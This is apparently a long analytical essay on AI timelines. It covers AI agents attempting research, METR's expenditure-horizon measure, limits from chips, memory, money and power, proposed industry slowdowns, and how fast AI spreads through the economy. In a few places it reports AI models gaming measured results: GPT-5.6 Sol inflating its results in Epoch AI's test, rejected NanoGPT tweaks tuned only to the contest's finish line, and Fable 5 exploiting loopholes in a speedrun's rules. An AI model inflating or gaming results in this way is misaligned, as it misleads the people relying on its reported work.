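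The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for chips. The reviewers scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering much better. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault they met, including repeated crashes on four rented machines. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers intervened only to repair a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

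The agents also started with sensible ideas, similar to the human teams' early approaches. Their mistake was to test these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and drop them too quickly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time arguing that no good detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few methods doesn't show that every method will fail.

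Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so more money would probably not have helped. Both could check the clock and their budgets at any time. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected it again.

The study's AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it found many of the same faults as the human experts. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, companies could use its reviews as the reward in reinforcement learning, and research judgement might then improve quickly. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their AI reviewer had this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have got both right.

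They repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. Unlike Opus, Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best idea. It found a real dataset to work with, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes, but Sol's paper still made no new contribution.

Sol reported its negative result honestly, although it had inflated its results in Epoch AI's test. Opus also reported its results honestly. One possible reason is that Epoch AI gave its models a score to beat, so a lucky run could look like a real improvement, whereas no single number could make a conference paper look good. If so, companies that want AI to improve a measured score will need to check its work especially carefully.

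The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been too harsh. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They disclose this and have published the reviews and most of the records. Their collaborators were not all so sceptical, and had given a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Bias is unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 for papers that also broke the conference's page limit, though it could explain a narrow rejection.

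### Comparing AI and people by cost

METR's "expenditure horizon" measures in money how much useful work AI can do, which a pass or fail on one project doesn't show. It is the budget at which AI and people would improve something by the same amount. AI would achieve more than people with a smaller budget and less with a larger one.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of pretraining loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two minutes in April 2026. Two leading contestants told METR they had spent a total of 142 hours on six of their records, for a combined improvement of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percent. After combining this with other estimates, METR settled on 16 hours per percent, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded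 the cost to $2,500.

If *A(B)* is the percentage improvement that AI finds with a budget of *B* dollars, the expenditure horizon is the budget at which

A(B) = B / 2,500

METR gave each of six models up to $10,000, including the cost of chips, to improve on a training-speed record set in March 2026. A model's horizon is the amount of spending at which it and a person would speed up training equally. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because they found nothing that held up when METR repeated the runs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, and at $3,300 it and a person would each have made training about 1.3% faster. With $10,000, Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, while people would have made it 4% faster at METR's estimated rate.

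These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of the human work, which METR considers very uncertain. The estimate is probably too low because it leaves out much of the reading and thinking that led to the records.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

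METR's measure builds on *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, which compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. AI finds the easy improvements, the low apples, quickly and cheaply, but if it can't reach the hard ones, spending more soon stops helping. The post describes an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set to work on his own training code. In about two days it tried some 700 changes and found around 20 improvements that he had missed. Together they made training about 11% faster. Opus 4.8 gained much less on NanoGPT, probably because 38 contestants had already spent two years improving it.

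The human contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." When each test takes as little compute as a NanoGPT run, AI can partly make up for having worse ideas by testing far more of them than a person can.

### Work that passes the tests but not the review

METR also asked the person who maintains the NanoGPT contest to review the improvements that the two best models had found. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer called one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data, the "coolest one". Most of the others were small adjustments to settings. Some of the rejected ideas worked only because they were tuned to the contest's exact finishing line, so they would be useless for training other models.

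METR had found a larger gap in ordinary programming. In August 2025 it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was usable without further work, typically because documentation was missing or the code was untidy. In a later study with newer models, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The gap had narrowed, but a benchmark based on the tests alone would still have overstated the amount of usable work by a factor of about two.

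These results fit the distinction between clean and messy work, but AI's performance also varies within technical work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### Limits of the tests

These conclusions rest on only a few projects: one training method, two conference papers and one speedrun. Other projects might have favoured AI more. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (SOTA means state of the art) reports that Fable 5 beat the best existing solution in a contest to train an image-recognition model quickly, where older models had made only marginal changes. According to the title, Fable also led at exploiting loopholes in the rules.

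The research that AI companies' progress depends on may also be easier for AI than a conference paper, if most of it consists of improving measured scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it consists of such work. People can also make up for AI's poor judgement by choosing the ideas themselves. Of these tests, only the developer trials measured what people and AI achieve together.

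Budgets were small by AI companies' standards. Kirgis and colleagues' agents each had $3,000 to last six days, while the median OpenAI researcher in October used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A company can also run hundreds of agents on the same question and keep the best result, although it would need a reliable way to recognise it.

The tested models were older or weaker than the best ones inside the companies. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they note that the company deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. That limit may partly explain Fable 5's poor result in Epoch AI's test. Progress has also been fast. GPT-5 had an expenditure horizon of zero, and within about a year new models had horizons in the thousands of dollars.

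Two tests suggest that newer models have improved most on well-defined problems. In Vals AI's *RSI Index*, a model has 24 hours and one chip to develop a program that compresses a dataset as tightly as possible. Fable 5.1's result was 9% larger than NNCP's, an existing compression program. Fable 5.2's was only 0.6% larger, at a cost of $443.

In the other test, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

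## What could slow progress: chips, money, power and deliberate limits

AI companies have improved their models partly by using several times more computing power every year. That growth can continue only while chipmakers, investors and power companies keep up. If it slows around 2030, a breakthrough that hasn't happened by then could take much longer. Most physical limits look unlikely to hold AI back much before 2029, but a loss of funding or a deliberate slowdown could do so sooner.

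### Why the odds may be best before 2030

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power behind the training of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose nobody knows how much more AGI would take, and each further tenfold increase has a 20% chance of being enough. If computing power grows by a factor of *g* in a year, then

chance of AGI that year = 1 − 0.8^(log₁₀ g)

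| Growth in computing power per year | Chance of AGI that year |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 14% |
| 2.5 times | 8% |
| 1.5 times | 4% |

The last row roughly represents a company whose spending stays flat while only its chips improve, giving about 49% more performance per dollar each year. The 20% is invented, but with any similar figure the yearly chance falls by more than two-thirds from the first row to the last. Better algorithms would raise the chance in every row, although finding them also takes staff and experiments.

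For this reason, 80,000 Hours calls 2028 to 2032 a make-or-break window. Until then, AI companies can grow by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses. By 2032, at current growth rates, AI would already have a huge share of all three, and training a single model might cost $1 trillion or more. A forecaster can therefore, without contradiction, think that AGI has a good chance of arriving in 2028 and a much lower chance in any one year of the 2030s.

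### The supply of chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, whose sales are not yet in the data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

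The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the total supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran systems such as social media recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' models.

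That leaves room to grow, but only for a few years. Suppose the two companies started with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year. If the world's total triples every year, as it did in 2025, they will have about 80% of it in late 2030. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's more recent figure, they will reach that share in early 2029. After that, they can't grow much faster than the world's supply.

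For the quadrupling to continue, the whole industry would then have to increase its spending about 2.7-fold a year, even allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up the economy dramatically. But it doesn't expect progress to stop in 2029, because companies would still be adding chips, buying better ones and finding better methods.

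The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power (4.6 times in a year compared with 2.6 times), largely because newer chips are much better at running agents. A company can therefore add AI researchers faster than it can add computing power for their experiments, which increases the likelihood of the bottleneck that Ege Erdil worries about.

Even so, customers want more than the industry can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In July, Wiblin noted that the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December. The cost of a given amount of computing power normally falls by about 30% a year. Wiblin blames chip-printing machines, which are so complex that the number in operation grows by only 20% a year.

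### Memory and electricity

A finished AI chip also needs fast memory, which a manufacturer has to package with the processor. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, memory and packaging, rather than processors, held back production in 2025. The market researcher IDC, in a forecast that Android Authority reported in December 2026, says AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of available memory capacity. AI's share can therefore at most double, and after that AI's memory supply can grow only as fast as the memory industry's total capacity. Of the physical inputs, memory looks the most likely to slow AI's growth within three years.

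Electricity will probably become a serious limit later. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 in 2025, and the company expects more than ten in 2027. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* summarises a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, which found that companies could probably overcome any limits on computing power, electricity and data up to 2030. Google has an interest in that finding, but it fits what companies have built since.

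A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must already have started most of the large sites that will open by the end of 2028. The largest now, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a larger one first, the computing power of the largest site will double about every 11 months until then, whereas Epoch AI found that it had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

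### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI expects industry-wide spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion this year.

These companies used to pay for construction with the cash their businesses brought in. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle would, in total, exceed the cash from their businesses in the third quarter. By late October, The Next Web reported, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than they took in. They can cover the difference from savings or by borrowing, but the more they borrow, the more they depend on investors' confidence.

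That confidence fell in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, dropped 5.5% in a day. Reuters reported worries about financing and whether AI spending would pay off. The PHLX index of chip companies fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Falling share prices make it harder for a company to raise money for its next data centre, but they don't stop work on one it has already paid for. Because data centres take two years to build, a funding cut in early 2027 would mainly reduce the number of sites opening in 2029 and later. The effect could come sooner if companies also cancelled chip orders or stopped work on half-built sites.

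However, the business is growing unusually fast. Wiblin estimates that 2026's investment must eventually bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return. He also estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for combined revenue of over $200 billion a year by December. If that revenue then doubled every year, it would pass $600 billion in mid-2028, though the companies will have spent much more by then. Anthropic's margin on running its models, which excludes the cost of research and training, also rose from 38% to more than 70% in the year to May 2026. A financing crisis is possible within three years, but revenue growth would probably have to slow sharply first.

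### Ord's argument about thinking time

In 2025 Toby Ord gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. He argued that much of the recent progress came from models reasoning at greater length, a gain that companies could not afford to repeat. Reasoning models beat older ones partly because reinforcement learning had made them more capable, and partly because they wrote much longer chains of reasoning before answering. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Ord assumed Anthropic had built it from. He estimated how much better the newer model would score if it wrote no more than the older one, credited that gain to training, and credited the rest to longer reasoning.

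| Benchmark | Gain from training | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the newer model's reasoning was up to 30 times as long, so an answer could cost 30 times as much. Each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the length again. According to 80,000 Hours, the world doesn't have enough chips for models to routinely produce reasoning ten or a hundred times longer.

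More reinforcement learning looked like a poor substitute, because a model may write hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its final answer was right, which is very little information for so much computing. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, concluded that this kind of training scales surprisingly poorly and that this "lengthens timelines". But in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he estimated that companies could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold, and then tenfold again, and he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

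Evidence since then has weakened the argument about cost. Wiblin, who had relied on it in January, partly withdrew it in July after Redwood Research analysed METR's tasks. Redwood found that AI still cost about 3% as much as human labour, even as the tasks got longer. Models were thinking longer mainly because the tasks were bigger. At 3%, a company could pay for about 30 times more thinking before AI cost as much as a person. If it tripled that spending every year relative to the human cost, the two would be equal in a little over three years.

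The price of any given ability also falls quickly. In late 2024 OpenAI spent $4,500 per question to pass a difficult reasoning test, ARC-AGI-1, and a year later it matched the result for $11. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell very fast across many benchmarks, although much of the progress at the frontier had needed more expensive models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that Ord had little data on reinforcement learning, and that companies have probably become much more efficient at reinforcement learning since the early reasoning models.

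80,000 Hours had also described reinforcement learning as an inefficient use of computing power. Several AI researchers objected that its main benefit is to let models do tasks they previously couldn't. Older models almost never completed software tasks that take a person more than about ten minutes, however much time they had for reasoning, while newer ones can do tasks that take hours. Longer reasoning helps with those tasks only because training made success possible.

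Ord's argument also started from the observation that pretraining had stalled. That stopped being true in 2026, when Anthropic's new pretraining run for Mythos brought a jump in ability and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply. As of November, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising by 14 points a year, as it had since the first reasoning models. Ord may well have been right about where the gains of 2024 and early 2025 came from, but companies found other ways to improve their models. His prediction of a slowdown from 2027 cannot be tested yet. Even if growth in computing power slows, progress might not slow at once, since METR found that larger training runs had not caused the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

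### Proposals to slow development

A deliberate slowdown could take effect within months. In September, Amodei proposed three steps towards one. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. According to Singh, this agreement might include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models become critically powerful, without halting training.

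On 30 November he published a more specific plan for a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that, under the plan, public agencies or licensed testers could block the training or release of a model. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has promised to wait.

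A 90-day wait before using a new model would delay progress by less than 90 days, because the company could continue its research with the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, the company would do as much in 90 days with the old model as in 60 days with the new one, so it would lose 30 days. Over four generations of models, the delay would total four months. Using a power to block training could delay progress much longer.

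OpenAI published its own proposal hours later. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits on how far AI may surpass people, and to raise each limit only after showing their safeguards are good enough. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also point out that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, which weakened its competitive position.

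The proposal doesn't specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. If companies set the limit at a pretraining loss of 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, OpenAI could reach it in 2027. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki wants developers to commit to staying below the limit until monitoring reaches "a certain concrete milestone". The length of the delay would therefore depend on how quickly monitoring improves.

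Such limits would cause the longest delays in the scenarios where AI advances fastest, because companies would reach them sooner and safety research would have less time to catch up. They would therefore reduce the chance of very early dates more than the chance of later ones. But to cause a long delay, an agreement would have to include nearly every developer close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download) was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. If other developers are about as close in AI research, a pause by the leaders alone might delay the first Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by little more than that.

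Congress has not yet imposed any such limit. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if it became law in January 2027, those measures would not start until mid-2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect SAR. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence altogether.

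### What a late arrival would prove

Most of the short forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, and allowing for one can lower the chances considerably. Suppose a forecaster thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, and gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without one and a 25% chance with one. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 25%, or 46%. So the forecaster can expect SAR by the end of 2028 if there is no slowdown, and still think it probably won't arrive by then.

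If SAR arrives late, a slowdown excuses the forecast only for the part of the delay it caused. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks could explain a delay of a month or two, but not of five years. The assumption also doesn't cover a shortage of memory or money, which a forecaster should have taken into account. If companies agree on strict limits in 2027, the fairest test of the short forecasts will be how fast AI was improving just before the limits took effect.

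## How long capable AI takes to change the economy

Even if nobody slows development and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives on time, most people's jobs could look much the same for years. Forecasters define transformative AI by its effects on society, and capable AI has to spread before it has those effects. Many cautious estimates are about when transformative AI will arrive, so they conflict with early forecasts of capable AI less than they seem to.

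Ege Erdil has given separate dates for capable AI and for its wider effect on the economy. In 2025 he told Patel that AI able to replace a remote worker would arrive around 2045. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, he put the wider change, measured as economic growth of more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, about 30 years away. Quoting only the second forecast made him sound about a decade more sceptical of AI's abilities than he was. His colleague Matthew Barnett expected rapid growth in 10 to 15 years, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Erdil has since moved his date for full automation to 2040.

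Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026). He also estimates the "diffusion gap", the time from that AI's arrival until AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives the gap a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten.

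If the two estimates are independent, the chance that such AI arrives by 2027 and takes over half of knowledge work within three years is 25% × 25%, or about 6%. They probably aren't independent, since AI that improves fast enough to arrive in 2027 may soon be good enough to speed up its own adoption. Even so, the chance of both can't exceed 25%. Alexander also expects AI to overtake the top human geniuses in most fields about four years after it can do ordinary knowledge work. In most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before businesses have finished adopting human-level AI.

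### The "normal technology" view

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI's large economic effects would take decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. When people asked them about 2027, they said it would look pretty much like 2025.

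"AI as Normal Technology" divides progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Benchmarks measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, and lawyers also have to prepare filings and choose a strategy, tasks that have no single correct answer.

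Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the gains hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently and giving them more freedom. Owners could learn how to do this only by experimenting, industry by industry.

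Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar obstacles. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI can't learn it by reading, and developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each company. Mistakes also slow adoption. Epic, a medical software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. As AI makes a task cheap, people move to work AI can't yet do, so the amount left to automate keeps changing.

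These arguments don't depend on AI improving slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep rising quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of change. In their example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Unlike many people who raise this objection, they also ask how regulators could speed up trials, so they regard the delay as partly a matter of choice.

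They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Their evidence is the test in which reviewers rejected both research papers that AI agents wrote. That test found a wide gap at one point in time, which doesn't show that the gap is growing. METR's results on designing tests suggest that AI is improving at open-ended work too, though perhaps more slowly.

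Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task that somebody can specify precisely, in an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*. People would keep the "interstitial" tasks, such as working out what to do next or handling something that has never come up before. If he is right, how much AI changes the economy depends on how much of a typical job consists of such tasks, which nobody has measured well.

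Software engineering is a useful test case because AI is unusually strong at it and regulators rarely intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it. AI shortens the building stage, but they think the other two will be hard to shorten even with much better models. Suppose the stages take 30, 50 and 20 days. Making the building stage ten times faster cuts the project from 100 days to 55, and the company still needs people for most of those days. Their evidence is persuasive about AI that helps engineers, but weaker about AI that could also decide what to build and deliver it, because no such AI exists to study.

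### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Sufficiently capable AI could plan its own adoption, unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory. Alexander points out that a company adopting computers needed technicians, security experts and special software. An AI able to do those jobs could connect itself to the company's systems and train the staff.

Patel (2025) made a similar argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, when he still expected a long wait for AGI. He compared AI that can do whole jobs to a new employee, and quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants manage to join an economy straight away. Patel argued that such an AI would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and an employer who had tested one copy would know what to expect from the next. He therefore called slow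 diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do the work.

If he is right, slow adoption so far is evidence that today's AI is limited, and is a poor guide to how fast better AI would spread. But the comparison with immigrants also exposes a weakness in the argument, because even a skilled foreign surgeon usually has to requalify before operating, and a hospital would face at least as many questions about an AI surgeon. Alexander thinks regulation is the main reason the diffusion gap might last more than ten years.

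*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor and the fullest one so far, argues that the speed of AI adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most careful ones. A hospital may spend years approving a sepsis tool, but its doctors can use ChatGPT today. The reply cites a survey in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

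Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures mislead. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys of doctors asked different questions, and a doctor who once checked a drug dose might count in the first but not the second. More broadly, they distinguish making AI available from people using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day.

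The AI Futures Project's other argument, which matters more for the short forecasts, is that the most important adopters in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies have few regulators to satisfy, know how to use the technology and start using each model as soon as they can. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is therefore hardly a reason to doubt that SAR could arrive in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they think most obstacles lie outside the AI, where a better design can't remove them.

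A shortage of chips could also slow the spread of very capable AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from spring 2026, Todd estimated that all the world's computing power could do the work of only about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities, well below the number of workers in the United States. If AI became a true substitute for an office worker within four years, he thinks the cost of renting a chip could rise from about $2 an hour towards $50, a typical American office wage. Employers would then save much less by switching to AI, at least until manufacturers made more chips.

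### Adoption, profits and growth

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had stopped rising.

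The flat profit figure has at least three possible explanations. AI may not be very useful outside a few kinds of work, as Patel's argument implies. Companies may still be reorganising, like the factory owners who had electric power but whose buildings weren't suited to it. Or AI may be useful to every company, with competition forcing them to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices. The survey also counts companies rather than measuring the size of the effect, so the share could stay at 37% while the effect on those companies grew.

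AI's effects on GDP and employment are also still small. Willison (2026), a programmer who summarised Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on software engineers, agrees that the data don't show AI causing mass unemployment.

Growth in particular has barely changed because people use generative AI for a small share of their working hours, and the productivity gain is only a fraction of that share. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. It estimated the gain in labour productivity at a quarter of that share, at most about 0.9%. A follow-up to the same survey found that people used generative AI for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. At the same ratio, the gain would be 1.4% over the almost three years since ChatGPT's release, which is hard to distinguish from normal economic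 fluctuations. For AI to add three percentage points to annual growth at this ratio, its share of all working hours would have to rise by 12 percentage points every year. Much faster growth would need AI that saves far more than a quarter of the time, or does the work alone.

### What the revenue of AI companies shows

AI companies' sales have grown far faster than any of these measures. In May, Anthropic's annualized revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12) was $47 billion. According to Wiblin, it had grown over the previous five and a half months at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that rate it would match world output in early 2028, so the rate can't last. But customers wouldn't spend tens of billions of dollars on something useless, and Wiblin now considers it a "dead argument" that AI is only a toy.

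Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding two companies with different growth rates. Suppose one company earns $80 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $20 million and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, though neither company's growth has sped up. Once the faster company earns most of the revenue, the total will grow at roughly that company's rate at the time.

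Revenue is also a rough measure of how far AI has to go. Patel notes that knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and argues that employers would pay trillions for AI that could replace these workers. The table starts from the $200 billion in annual revenue that Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach by December 2026.

| Growth in revenue per year | Reaches $2 trillion | Reaches $20 trillion |
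|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | January 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 4.7-fold | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 |
| 3.2-fold | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
| 2-fold | Spring 2030 | Mid-2033 |

The first three rows use growth rates that the industry has reached, and all three give revenue in the trillions within about two years. But sales usually grow more slowly as a company gets bigger, and the world's supply of AI computing power has been growing only about threefold a year. To grow faster than that for long, the companies would have to charge more or get more paid work out of each chip.

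Revenue is an uncertain guide to how much labour AI replaces, because AI is much cheaper than people on the tasks it can do, and cost about 3% as much on METR's tasks. If all $200 billion of revenue paid for work at that price, AI would be doing the work of people who earn almost $7 trillion, and a change that large would be obvious in the employment figures. Most of the spending must therefore go to other uses, such as speeding up people who keep their jobs or producing work that nobody would have paid a person to do, or to attempts that fail.

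### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how slowly a technology can spread after it works. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the development of Waymo's cars back about 20 years and contrasts it with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that needed three hours of training to surpass every human chess player. AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself on a computer, where losing did no harm, while Waymo had to test each stage in painstaking field trials. The British magazine Prospect also attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to the many unusual situations they have to handle.

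Fortune reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, six years after its public service began. That is about one ride a week for every 700 Americans. If the number doubled every year, it would pass 100 million a week in 2034, which is still less than one ride for every three Americans.

Poor safety doesn't explain the small numbers. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November California barred them from freeways, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but continued on city streets. It had also issued two recalls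 by the end of the month, one for a fault it couldn't yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Waymo's cars run the same software, so a mistake by a few of them is a reason to stop them all, whereas a person who drives into a closed road might lose only their own licence. Rare failures can therefore delay a system whose average record is much better than people's. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case where protecting existing arrangements has gone too far.

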